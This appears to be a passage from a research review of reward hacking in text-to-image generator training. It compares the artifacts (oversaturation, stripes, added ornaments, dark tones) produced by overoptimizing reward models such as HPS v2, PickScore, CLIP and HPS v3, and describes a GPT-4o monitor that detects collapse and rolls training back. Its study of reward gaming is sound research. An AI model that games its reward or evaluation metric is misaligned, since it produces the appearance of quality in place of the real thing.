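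A second test by Ba and colleagues makes the problem look smaller. It takes pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset of app users' choices used to train PickScore, and adds a third image that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from a refined prompt. The test treats this third image as the best of the three. In 72% of cases, HPS v2 scored it above the image the user had chosen. PickScore did so in 75% and the LAION predictor in 78%, but ImageReward did so in only 58% and CLIP in 53%.

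HPS v2 and PickScore usually rank the richer image first in the second test, which seems to contradict the earlier table. The generators probably explain the difference. In the six-generator test, the same generator made both images, so any difference in score came mainly from the added detail. In the second test, the richer image also came from a newer and stronger generator than the images in Pick-a-Pic. Its better rendering seems to have raised its score more than the extra detail lowered it.

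### Why detail can cost points

Ba and colleagues explain the penalty by comparing how much information the image and the prompt contain. They divide the information in an image v into a part it shares with the prompt t, written I(v;t), and a part that the prompt doesn't mention, written I(v|t). The CLIP score then behaves roughly like

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v;t) / √( I(t) · ( I(v;t) + I(v|t) ) )

Detail that the prompt doesn't mention appears only in the denominator, so it can only lower the score. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. An image that shows all 4 and adds 5 more scores 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67. If it adds 12, the score falls to 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.5. An image that shows only 3 of the 4 units but adds just 1 scores 3/√(4 × 4), or 0.75, the highest of the three.

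On this account, the same reward model can help a weak generator and harm a strong one. While a generator still leaves out things that are in the prompt, adding them is the easiest way to raise its score. Once it includes nearly all of them, the main way left to raise the score is to remove things that aren't in the prompt.

The formula is more of an analogy than a derivation. CLIP compares the directions of two vectors, and nothing guarantees that the vectors measure information in this way. The explanation also fits plain CLIP better than the models fine-tuned from it, because their training encouraged higher scores for some kinds of detail that the prompt didn't request.

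### The replacement scores ICT and HP

Ba and colleagues propose two new scores. ICT (image-contained-text) measures how much of the prompt the image contains, and is meant to ignore whatever else is there. Its training labels start from the CLIP score but stop rising at a threshold θ:

C(image, prompt) = min( CLIP(image, prompt) / θ, 1 )

If θ were 0.30, an image with a CLIP score of 0.24 would get a label of 0.8, while images with scores of 0.30 and 0.40 would both get 1. The image from the refined prompt gets 1 whatever its CLIP score. The image the user rejected can't get a higher label than the one they chose, and an image paired with an unrelated prompt gets 0. Ba's team then fine-tuned CLIP to reproduce these labels.

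HP (high preference) scores the image without using the prompt, as the LAION predictor does. It learned to score the refined-prompt image above the user's choice, and the user's choice above the rejected image, with a minimum gap between their scores. Multiplying HP by ICT is meant to account for the prompt, because an image that doesn't match its prompt should have an ICT score near zero and therefore a low product.

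On the test with three images, both new scores, ICT and HP, ranked the refined-prompt image first every time. But all the refined-prompt images came from one generator, so a model could get a perfect result just by recognizing that generator's look. On pairs that app users had judged, ICT and HP matched the user's choice about 65% of the time, compared with 75% for PickScore. The six-generator test is more encouraging because recognizing a generator's look doesn't help there. HP rose for all six generators and ICT for five.

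The best evidence for the new scores is a human evaluation. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on each score and asked ten annotators to compare the results on 300 prompts. The version trained on HP beat the base model in 71% of comparisons, the one trained on ICT in 56%, and the one trained on their product in 67%. The version trained on the product also beat one trained on PickScore in 71% of comparisons. HP therefore seems to capture something people want, at least over 3,000 training steps.

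### Newer images, oil paintings and soft textures

Another criticism of older reward models is that they learned from older images. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, note that the data behind HPS v2 lacked high-quality photographs and images from any generator later than Stable Diffusion 2.0. They built a test set that includes both and measured how often each model agreed with people's choices. Accuracy was lower on the new set than on the HPS v2 test set, falling from 83% to 65% for HPS v2, from 80% to 66% for PickScore, from 77% to 60% for the LAION predictor and from 74% to 59% for ImageReward. Their HPS v3 dropped less, from 85% to 77%, but it had the advantage of training on the newer kind of data.

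That advantage comes from both a larger model and new data. HPS v3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a larger vision-language model. When Ma's team trained Qwen2-VL only on the older HPS v2 data, it reached 67% on the new test. A CLIP model trained on the new data reached 64%, while Qwen2-VL trained on the new data reached 77%. CLIP-based scorers may therefore be unable to make some of these distinctions whatever data they learn from.

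The older models still rank whole generators fairly well. HPS v2's ranking of the benchmark's generators had a correlation of 0.87 with the human ranking. But HPS v2 gave the same average score to three strong generators, Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev. Reward training of a modern generator compares good images with other good images, where these scores are least informative.

Ma and colleagues also report that the open-source aesthetic predictor has a "strong preference for oil painting". They trained a replacement on 20,000 newly rated images and used it to select photographs. Their finding fits the drift toward paintings in the early training papers. Because it comes from scoring alone, a generator's training algorithm cannot have caused it.

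The image-generation company Krea describes a different bias in the same predictor. In an announcement quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), Krea writes that the predictor favors pictures of women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. Krea developed FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs, whose page *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents the model as a way to avoid the oversaturated "AI look". *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of online notes, describes the same preference for soft focus and brightness in PickScore, ImageReward and HPS v2. These are developers' impressions, without published counts, and Krea was promoting a product it had designed to look different.

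Krea's description is compatible with Ba's finding that the LAION predictor gives higher scores to richer images, because Ba's refined prompts add content and style, whereas Krea's complaint concerns surfaces. An oil painting, for example, can be full of ornaments and dramatic light and still have smooth skin and cloth. The evidence for a bias toward simple images therefore comes from scores that compare the image with the prompt, while the evidence for a bias toward smooth images comes mainly from the LAION predictor, which doesn't use the prompt.

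Lee and colleagues warn that aesthetic and quality models may reject a blurry photograph even when the blur is deliberate. This is compatible with a bonus for blurry backgrounds, because a sharp face in front of a soft background differs from a picture that is blurred all over. A test that measured only whether blur raises scores would mix the two cases.

### From a preference to an artifact

The features a reward model prefers in existing images are not necessarily the ones that training amplifies. Amplification depends on how much a feature raises the score, how often the generator already produces it and how strongly training optimizes the score. As before, the ideal solution under a KL penalty multiplies a feature's odds by exp(gain in score / β).

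Suppose 20% of a generator's images have very strong color, which adds 0.01 to the score, and one in 10,000 has a glowing outline, which adds 0.05, with the two features occurring independently. A test on a few hundred images would find the bonus for color but almost certainly miss the one for outlines. The invented numbers below illustrate the effect of training.

| Penalty weight β | Images with strong color | Images with a glowing outline |
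|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 65% | 69% |

With the weaker penalty, the ideal solution favors the outline over the color, but real training may not follow that solution. A policy-gradient method can reinforce only what appears in its samples, and the outline might never appear. Reward backpropagation could move the generator toward the outline gradually, without first producing a complete example.

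Repeated selection falls between scoring and training. Ma and colleagues had four generators make images for a prompt and used a reward model to choose the generator with the highest average score. That generator then made a batch of images. The researchers partly covered the best-scoring image with new noise and started the next batch from it. After four rounds, selection by PickScore had led to oversaturated colors and images that didn't fit their prompts. The generators' weights never changed, so repeated selection was enough to produce these artifacts. Someone who scored each image only once could easily have missed them.

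In the fixed-image test, richer prompts slightly lowered PickScore for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, from 22.03 to 22.01, which suggests that training on PickScore should remove detail. When Ba and colleagues trained the generator on it, the images instead gained detail, but their style and color became distorted. PickScore rose to 22.72, while accuracy for requested colors on GenEval fell from 0.80 to 0.74. The gain in PickScore was about 30 times the drop in the fixed-image test, so training evidently changed the images in ways that raised the score much more than making them plainer would have.

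## Which artifacts each reward model produces in training

The most direct way to link an artifact to a reward model is to train the same generator separately on each reward and compare the images. Two studies did this with quite different kinds of rewards. Hong and colleagues trained the autoregressive generator Janus-Pro with reinforcement learning. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with reward backpropagation.

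Both studies found oversaturated color in generators trained against HPS v2, although their generators and training methods had little in common. The other rewards produced different artifacts, and for most of these rewards the evidence comes from a single study.

### Vivid color or plain scenes

Hong's team trained Janus-Pro models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each size had four separate runs, each with a different reward. The rewards were HPS (the paper cites v2), the object detector Grounding DINO, ORM (the vision-language judge of prompt fit), and HPS combined with Grounding DINO.

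Training on HPS produced vibrant backgrounds and striking, often oversaturated colors, while objects became less accurate and less well placed. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simpler scenes built around the requested object. This fits what these two rewards measure, and a rich background may also make the object harder to detect.

The scores changed in line with the images. Training on HPS raised the HPS and LAION aesthetic scores but lowered the Grounding DINO and ORM scores. In the smaller model, training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the score used as the reward and lowered HPS, the LAION score and the image-quality score DeQA. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (another measure of prompt fit) did not rise steadily in any run. PickScore is the most informative of these because it is so similar to HPS that it should have risen too if the two shared all their errors.

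Hong and colleagues also tested the trained models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge. The prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", for example, should produce an image of mooncakes. The language model GPT-4o rated each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
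|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Every reward improved the smaller model on all three ratings. In the larger model, HPS raised aesthetics by 0.10 but lowered realism by about 0.07, and Grounding DINO lowered realism slightly. The same reward can evidently make a weak generator's images more realistic and a stronger generator's less realistic. Adding ArtifactReward, the team's artifact detector, to HPS in the larger model raised realism to 0.66 and lowered aesthetics to 0.58. So part of the aesthetic gain from HPS probably came from the exaggerated look that made the images less realistic.

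Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier and more even gains, but the images still looked saturated. Hong and colleagues attribute this to training that still favored gains in HPS.

### Structural artifacts under every reward

Bent rackets, duplicated limbs and fused bodies appeared in all four runs, which Hong and colleagues call a universal failure of current rewards. It is less clear that training caused these flaws. Their main sample images compare models trained with and without ArtifactReward but leave out the base model. They also report no meaningful rise in the ArtifactReward score in any run, which means training didn't remove structural flaws but doesn't show that it added any.

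The WISE ratings are also inconclusive about whether these rewards worsen structural flaws. Realism rose in all four runs of the smaller model, which would be surprising if training had badly damaged the shapes of objects. It fell in two runs of the larger model, but unnatural color can also lower a realism rating. The safest reading is that these rewards leave structural flaws in place and may worsen them in some generators but not others.

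The rewards may also differ in how often such flaws occur. Hong and colleagues give examples from a second benchmark, with prompts such as "a photo of a cow". They say that the typical fault of HPS training was unnatural color, and that training on Grounding DINO and ORM frequently led to duplicated or distorted objects.

### How Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo broke down

Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four rewards: the CLIP score, HPS v2, and their own ICT and HP. The generator made each image in four denoising steps, and the gradient passed through the last two. Classifier-free guidance was off, so it can't be the source of the strong colors in this study. Each reward led to a different kind of breakdown:

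- The CLIP score led to pixelated texture and lost detail, so that images looked blurry.
- HPS v2 led to severe oversaturation, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes.
- HP led to artifacts along edges and oversaturated transitions between colors.
- ICT led to the mildest breakdown, with overly smooth transitions and a loss of depth.

A vision-language model wrote these descriptions by summarizing what was wrong with degraded images the researchers had collected from training on each reward. The researchers then gave the summaries to GPT-4o, which monitored later training runs for early signs of a breakdown and removed the reward that seemed responsible.

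Human experts checked part of this work by labeling the type of collapse in a set of example images and assessing 200 images for reward hacking. GPT-4o agreed with them on 90.5% of the 200, and two open-weight models agreed on 87.5% and 84.0%. The high agreement suggests that the breakdowns are easy to see, but it doesn't confirm each detail of the descriptions, such as the stripes or the loss of depth, which nobody measured separately. The group that did this work also developed ICT and HP, so it had an interest in finding that ICT broke down only mildly.

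One run provides more direct evidence than a resemblance between images, because the artifacts disappeared after GPT-4o removed the suspected rewards. The run started with all four rewards. GPT-4o soon detected oversaturation, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes, removed HPS v2 and returned to an earlier checkpoint. Training then continued for several hundred steps without those signs. When pixelated texture appeared, GPT-4o removed the CLIP score, and the run continued on ICT and HP without another breakdown. But this was a single run, and GPT-4o judged it with prior information about which flaws to expect from each reward.

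Another result is harder to fit with the paper's explanation. The researchers followed one prompt through training, generating 50 images at each checkpoint, and experts judged that HPS began causing reward hacking at the second checkpoint. But the average HPS score fell from 0.256 at the first checkpoint to 0.224 at the last, while the ICT score rose from 0.78 to 0.87 and the HP score hardly changed. If the generator had been exploiting HPS, the HPS score should have risen. Either the images had degraded so far that even HPS scored them lower, or another reward was driving the change, and a single prompt isn't enough to tell which.

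### Why the joint collapse rate favors HPS

Ba and colleagues also propose a numerical sign of reward hacking, the joint collapse rate. This is the share of images that score worse than the base model's on all four rewards. They calculated it for the best checkpoint of each single-reward run.

| Training reward | Beats base model on the training reward | Joint collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| ICT | 57% | 10.2% |
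| CLIP score | 53% | 9.1% |
| HP | 90% | 4.1% |
| HPS v2 | 88% | 3.1% |

By joint collapse rate, ICT is the worst reward and HPS v2 the best, the reverse of what the visual descriptions suggest. This is because an image counts as collapsed only if its score on the training reward also falls. Training on HPS v2 raised the HPS score for 88% of prompts, so the joint collapse rate could not exceed about 12%, however bad the images looked. A reward that is easy to exploit therefore tends to get a low collapse rate.

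The model trained on HPS v2 beat the base model on 37% of prompts by CLIP score and 42% by HP. The model trained on HP beat it on 44% by CLIP score but 57% by HPS v2. Training on either preference reward therefore reduced prompt fit, as measured by CLIP score, even at the best checkpoints, before the breakdowns described above.

### Whether the training method changes the artifact

Ba and colleagues also claim that overoptimizing a given reward produces much the same artifacts whichever optimization method is used. The artifacts would then be a signature of that reward. The group's detector depends on such signatures, so the group has a stake in the claim.

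The claim is based on a narrow comparison. The paper's methods include training on one reward, training on weighted sums of rewards, merging the weights of separately trained models, and setting different score targets for different prompts. They differ mostly in how they combine rewards or set targets. All of them use reward backpropagation, and the main experiments all use the same generator. The paper doesn't include a policy-gradient method, which would be the most likely to produce a different result.

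Other studies fill part of this gap. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2 with Flow-GRPO and got oversaturated images. Clark's team had already seen more colorful images after training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS v2 with reward backpropagation. Including Janus-Pro, strong color under HPS v2 has now appeared in four generators and with both kinds of training, so the claim holds up well for this artifact.

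Other effects of HPS v2 appear less consistently. When Ma and colleagues, who developed HPS v3, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS v2 with DanceGRPO, the images gained meaningless accessories, objects that the prompt didn't mention, and decorative lights and spots. *GARDO* describes "unnecessary or even undesired details" in FLUX.1-dev after training on HPS v2 with Flow-GRPO. Neither paper mentions stripes. Both runs used policy gradients, whereas Ba's stripes came from reward backpropagation. Shen and colleagues saw the closest parallel to the stripes, grid-like artifacts in cyberpunk images, after backpropagating gradients from HPS v2.1 into FLUX.1-dev.

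Such a difference would make sense because generators often produce jewelry, sparkles and extra objects, which policy gradients can then reinforce, while fine stripe patterns are so rare that probably only backpropagation could build them up. The existing reports are too few to confirm this, and they involve different generators. A good test would be to train the same generator on HPS v2 once with each method, stop both runs at the same HPS score, and count stripes and ornaments.

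The added ornaments may still be consistent with the fixed-image tests, in which HPS v2 gave slightly lower scores to richer images, because those tests averaged over many kinds of detail. A few kinds, such as points of light, could raise the score even if added detail usually lowers it, and training would favor those kinds.

### Bright images from one reward and dark ones from another

Wang and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev on the vision-language judge UnifiedReward. They used the same algorithm and 5,000 training prompts as in their HPS v2 run, and compared the models from identical starting noise. As the UnifiedReward score rose, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style, whereas the HPS v2 run had made the colors too strong. Because the two runs were otherwise nearly identical, this difference is good evidence that the reward largely determines the tone of the image.

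This result is also more credible than most criticism of a rival's reward, because Wang led the development of UnifiedReward. But the paper promotes a new method, in which a judge compares images in pairs instead of scoring them one by one, and the examples of darkening support the argument for that method.

Adding the CLIP score to HPS v2 reduced the oversaturation but didn't eliminate it. Shen and colleagues say one reason for using this pair is that CLIP tends toward underexposed images, which should offset the strong color from HPS v2.1. They argue that such a mixture only trades one bias against another. The remaining oversaturation, along with the saturated images from Hong's combination of HPS and Grounding DINO, suggests that HPS can set the color of an image even when it supplies only part of the reward.

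Wang's HPS v2 run produced oversaturated images, yet its held-out scores were higher than the base model's: PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.62, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34 and the aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20. A rise in PickScore therefore does not guarantee that training on HPS v2 has kept the colors natural. In Ba's best HPS v2 checkpoint, PickScore instead fell slightly, from 22.74 to 22.69, and in Hong's run it showed no clear trend.

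### Red, purple and overexposed images

Shen and colleagues make the most specific claims about color. They write that HPS v2 gives higher scores to images with reddish tones, PickScore to purple images, and ImageReward to images with overexposed regions. If this is right, a viewer could guess which reward a generator was trained on from its color cast alone.

The claims appear in the paper's introduction without measurements of hue or brightness, and the experiments don't test them. The question annotators answered about hacked images didn't cover tint or exposure. The main comparison of training methods used only HPS v2.1. Shen's team also trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, but the flaw they discuss in that experiment is smoothness, not a purple cast.

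Ma and colleagues, who developed HPS v3, ran an experiment that could have supported the claims. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS v2, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v3, with the same algorithm and number of steps. They report that HPS v3 gave more natural saturation and smoother lighting than the other rewards, but they don't mention red, purple or overexposed images. This omission isn't strong evidence against the claims, because they were presenting a new reward model and didn't need to describe every fault of the older ones.

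Two earlier results are compatible with the claims but much less specific, since neither identifies a hue. Fan and colleagues saw oversaturated colors when they trained on ImageReward without a KL penalty, and Ba's group found in 2025 experiments that PickScore training distorted color.

Researchers could easily check the claims by generating images from the base model and the tuned models with the same prompts and starting noise, then comparing the average red, green and blue values and the share of pure white pixels. They could also tint ordinary photographs and see whether the matching reward model gives the tinted versions higher scores. Until someone does this, the reports of color casts are best treated as observations by people who have looked at many such images.

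Shen's team reports that after FLUX.1-dev was trained on HPS v2.1 with DanceGRPO, some of its images had excessive gloss and pronounced highlights along edges. Ba's group lists edge artifacts under HP, so a bright outline isn't reliable evidence of which reward caused it.

### Conflicting evidence on HPS v3

HPS v3's developers expected it to be harder to exploit than HPS v2. In their DanceGRPO comparison, training with HPS v3 produced fewer distortions and far fewer ornaments than training with HPS v2. This is the only direct comparison of the two versions described here. The training was short, and the developers selected and judged the sample images themselves.

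*FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, also reports reward hacking under HPS v3. Their own method trains a second network to tell the generator's images from those of a stronger model, then rewards the generator when the network can't tell them apart. For comparison, they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS v3 alone, once with reward backpropagation and once with a policy-gradient method. UniGenBench and DPG-Bench in the table measure how well images follow their prompts.

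| Training of FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | DPG-Bench | HPS v3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 51.8 | 76.7 | 8.7 | 3.30 |
| Imitation of the stronger model's images | 58.2 | 80.3 | 9.3 | 3.31 |
| HPS v3 alone, backpropagation | 58.5 | 82.2 | 12.2 | 3.43 |
| HPS v3 alone, policy gradient | 61.3 | 84.1 | 12.6 | 3.45 |
| FAIL alone, backpropagation | 62.2 | 84.1 | 10.8 | 3.39 |
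| FAIL and HPS v3, backpropagation | 60.9 | 84.5 | 12.9 | 3.48 |

When HPS v3 is the only reward and training uses backpropagation, prompt-following scores are higher than the base model's and at least as high as those of the model trained by imitation. UnifiedReward also rose. The paper says the prompt-following scores "degrade significantly", and they are lower than with FAIL alone, but none of these held-out scores shows that training on HPS v3 made the generator worse than before.

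The run with both rewards also reached a higher HPS v3 score (12.9) than the run on HPS v3 alone (12.2). Overoptimization would normally give the run on HPS v3 alone the higher score, so that run may instead have been unstable or inefficient.

Promptfoo's *Reward Hacking Via Adversarial Imitation*, an entry in a vendor's online catalog of AI vulnerabilities, reports that the FLUX.1-dev images had severe oversaturation and high-frequency noise. The entry summarizes the FAIL paper and adds no experiments. It assigns the HPS v3 score of 12.94 to the run without FAIL and gives a UniGenBench score of 66.86, neither of which matches the table above. The entry may be based on an earlier version of the paper, but it is weak evidence for linking HPS v3 to any particular artifact.

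*Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a different failure in a system that learns to choose sampling settings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. When HPS v3 served as the reward, images won more comparisons judged by HPS v3, but for most settings they won fewer judged by Google's Gemini model. For one prompt that asked for a black-and-white image, HPS v3 scored a color image 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28. The paper reports that the trained system took on the same bias toward color.

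This example suggests only that HPS v3 can favor attractive color over an explicit request. It doesn't show oversaturation, because a color image with natural tones would violate the request just as much. The sources disagree about color quality under HPS v3, and there is little evidence on either side.

### The LAION aesthetic predictor since 2025

More recent studies mostly use the LAION aesthetic predictor to evaluate images, not to train generators. In Hong's experiments, for example, the LAION score rose as HPS training made the images more vivid, but Hong never used it as the reward. Shen and colleagues trained a generator on Aesthetic Predictor V2.5, a newer model with the same purpose. They show that their method reduces reward hacking of this predictor, but they don't describe the hacked images.

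The evidence that training against the LAION predictor leads to drawings, paintings and near-identical images therefore still comes from the early experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Several teams saw these effects with both kinds of training, so the finding is well supported for those generators. A training run on a modern generator could test whether the same effects appear there, and could also test Krea's complaint about soft textures.

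### Reward models and their artifacts

In the table below, "strong" means that several teams saw the artifact with different training methods. "Moderate" means that at least two teams describe something similar, or that one team made a well-controlled comparison. "Limited" means that one team describes the artifact from images. "Weak" means that the experiment behind the claim isn't clearly described, or that the claim comes from a secondhand account.

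| Reward | Artifact | Generator | Training method | Source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | Oversaturated or very vivid color | Janus-Pro, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 Turbo, FLUX.1-dev | Backpropagation and reinforcement learning | Hong and colleagues; Ba and colleagues, 2026; Wang and colleagues; Clark and colleagues | Strong |
| HPS v2 | Unrequested ornaments, objects and light spots | Stable Diffusion 1.4, FLUX.1-dev | DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO | Ma and colleagues, *HPSv3*; *GARDO* | Moderate; both sources promote an alternative |
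| HPS v2 | Vertical stripes and distorted sharpness | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | Backpropagation | Ba and colleagues, 2026 | Limited; one source |
| HPS v2.1 | Gloss and bright edges | FLUX.1-dev | DanceGRPO | Shen and colleagues | Limited; one source |
| HPS v2 | Reddish tones | Not specified | Not specified | Shen and colleagues | Weak; one source, no measurement |
| HPS v3 | Oversaturation and high-frequency noise | FLUX.1-dev | Backpropagation | Promptfoo, summarizing Ma and colleagues, *FAIL* | Weak and disputed; HPS v3's developers saw more natural color |
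| HPS v3 | Color despite a request for black and white | Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX | Learned sampling settings | *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* | Limited; one source, one example |
| PickScore | Smooth surfaces with little detail | FLUX.1-dev | Backpropagation | Shen and colleagues | Limited and disputed; detail increased in the 2025 experiments by Ba's group |
| PickScore | Purple tones | Not specified | Not specified | Shen and colleagues | Weak; one source, no measurement |
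| ImageReward | Oversaturated color and unnatural shapes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Policy gradient without a KL penalty | Fan and colleagues | Limited; one source, few prompts |
| ImageReward | Overexposed areas | Not specified | Not specified | Shen and colleagues | Weak; one source, no measurement |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Drawings and paintings; near-identical images | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | Backpropagation and policy gradient | Black and colleagues; Clark and colleagues; Prabhudesai and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Strong for these generators, untested on newer ones |
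| CLIP score | Pixelated texture and blur | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | Backpropagation | Ba and colleagues, 2026 | Limited; one source |
| HP | Edge artifacts and oversaturated color transitions | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | Backpropagation | Ba and colleagues, 2026 | Limited; one source |
| ICT | Mild smoothing and loss of depth | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | Backpropagation | Ba and colleagues, 2026 | Limited; one source, which developed the reward |
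| UnifiedReward | Unnaturally dark images | FLUX.1-dev | Flow-GRPO | Wang and colleagues | Moderate; one source, well controlled |
| Grounding DINO; ORM | Plain scenes centered on the object | Janus-Pro | Reinforcement learning | Hong and colleagues | Moderate; one source, well controlled |
| HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM, and HPS with Grounding DINO | Structural artifacts | Janus-Pro | Reinforcement learning | Hong and colleagues | Moderate that they persist, weak that training adds them |

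## How soon each artifact appears during training

Few papers report when artifacts first appear, because most researchers compare images from the end of training or from their best checkpoint (a saved copy of the generator). When a paper does report a time, it is usually in one remark about one run. The most detailed timeline comes from Ba and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four rewards at once.

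### Two breakdowns in one run

GPT-4o inspected the images every 100 steps, where a step is one update of the generator's weights. The table shows when each reward removal and each rollback (a return to an earlier checkpoint) happened.

| Step | Rewards in use | What GPT-4o saw | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | CLIP score, HPS v2, ICT, HP | Oversaturation, distorted sharpness, vertical stripes | Dropped HPS v2 and returned to step 100 |
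| 300, 400 and 500 | CLIP score, ICT, HP | No damage | Continued |
| 600 | CLIP score, ICT, HP | Pixelated texture, lost detail | Dropped the CLIP score and returned to step 500 |
| Up to 800 | ICT, HP | No damage | Switched to a second training mode |

Because the checks were 100 steps apart, the oversaturation and stripes could have begun anywhere between steps 100 and 200, and the pixelation between steps 500 and 600. GPT-4o's misjudgments could add to this uncertainty. It agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time, so if its errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong verdict in the eight checks through step 800 would be about 55%.

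The rollbacks are a bigger obstacle to comparing when the two artifacts appeared. The generator that showed oversaturation had trained on all four rewards for 200 updates. The one that showed pixelation had trained on all four for 100 updates, then on three, without HPS v2, for another 400 or 500. The number is 500 if the step count restarted from 100 after the first rollback and 400 if it continued, but Ba's team doesn't state which.

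Dropping HPS v2 made the CLIP score a larger part of the remaining objective, which could have made the pixelation appear earlier. If HPS v2 had stayed, its stripes and strong colors might have hidden the pixelation or prevented it. The run therefore doesn't show that the CLIP score takes three times as long as HPS v2 to ruin images. It also doesn't show when artifacts from ICT or HP appear, since both can damage images but neither had caused visible damage here by step 800.

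Both dates are probably later than they would be in ordinary training, because Ba's method limits how far it pushes scores up. For each prompt, the researchers made 50 images and then trained the generator toward the best combinations of scores among them. When they trained on a single reward or a weighted sum instead, the share of images that beat the base model on all four scores soon fell.

HPS v2 failed before the CLIP score, which fits poorly with the team's theory that rewards that predict human choices poorly are more prone to reward hacking. In the team's test, the CLIP score predicted 60% of choices correctly and HPS v2 predicted 73%, so by this theory the CLIP score should have failed first.

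### Visible damage under a falling score

The table gives the average scores for the one prompt that Ba and colleagues followed through training. Experts judged that damage typical of HPS v2 first appeared at step 200.

| Average score | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 0.2556 | 0.2528 | 0.2448 | 0.2296 | 0.2238 |
| CLIP score | 0.2879 | 0.2673 | 0.2200 | 0.1917 | 0.1592 |
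| ICT | 0.7835 | 0.8329 | 0.8729 | 0.8580 | 0.8658 |
| HP | 0.7792 | 0.7796 | 0.7802 | 0.7799 | 0.7804 |

The HPS v2 score fell at every checkpoint, by 12% in total, whereas the textbook picture of overoptimization has it rising. The first drop, between steps 100 and 200, was only 0.0028, small enough to be chance with 50 images per checkpoint. Someone watching only this score would have noticed nothing unusual when the experts first saw damage.

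The researchers don't report which rewards this run used, so several explanations remain open. The table has no values for the base model, so the HPS v2 score could have risen before step 100 and fallen afterward. The prompt may also be unusual, since even training on HPS v2 alone failed to raise that score for about 12% of prompts.

A third possibility is that the reward stopped including HPS v2 at step 200, as it did in the run with rollbacks. That would explain the later decline in the HPS v2 score, but not the 45% decline in the CLIP score, which would still have been part of the reward.

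Ba's team formally defines reward hacking as a case where at least one score exceeds the highest value that acceptable images for the prompt can reach, while quality drops below the acceptable minimum. A falling HPS v2 average is no evidence that HPS v2 met the first condition. The experts judged the images by how they looked, so it is safer to say that the damage resembled the damage associated with HPS v2 than that HPS v2 caused it.

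The team also tested a statistical warning sign, the KL divergence between the distribution of scores at a checkpoint and a reference distribution. (The KL penalty in training compares images, not scores.) At step 200, the divergence jumped for all four rewards, for example from 9.2 to 20.0 for HPS v2 and from 4.8 to 14.2 for HP. This timing matches the experts' but doesn't identify the reward responsible. By step 300, the divergence for HPS v2 had dropped to 5.3, lower than before the damage, and at step 500 it was back at 19.6. An alarm based on the HPS v2 divergence would have gone off at step 200 and then stopped while the images were still getting worse.

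### Training on the CLIP score alone

Another of Ba's runs used only the CLIP score and matches the textbook pattern much more closely. The table shows how far each average score had moved from the base model's.

| Score | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score (the reward) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS v2 | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
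| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Up to step 200, the CLIP score rose with almost no loss in the two preference scores, which then began to drop. Between steps 300 and 400, the CLIP score gained less than one percentage point while HP lost more than three. Stopping at step 200 would have kept nearly half of the CLIP gain and avoided nearly all of the loss in preference scores.

The 4.38% drop in HP is larger than it looks, because HP scores barely vary. The drop is about 0.034, while the average HP scores of all the tuned models in the paper's main comparison lie within 0.005 of each other. The drop in HPS v2 is about 0.007, well within the 0.019 range of those models' HPS v2 scores.

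Ba and colleagues don't say when pixelation became visible in this run. If it began when the preference scores fell, it came between steps 200 and 400, well before step 600 in the run with rollbacks. That would suggest the other rewards delayed the artifacts from the CLIP score.

### Onsets in policy-gradient training

Wang and colleagues report the most precise onset for a policy-gradient method. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2 with Flow-GRPO, image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe oversaturation, while the HPS v2 score kept rising. When they used UnifiedReward instead, the dark tone developed later and more gradually, but they don't report at which step.

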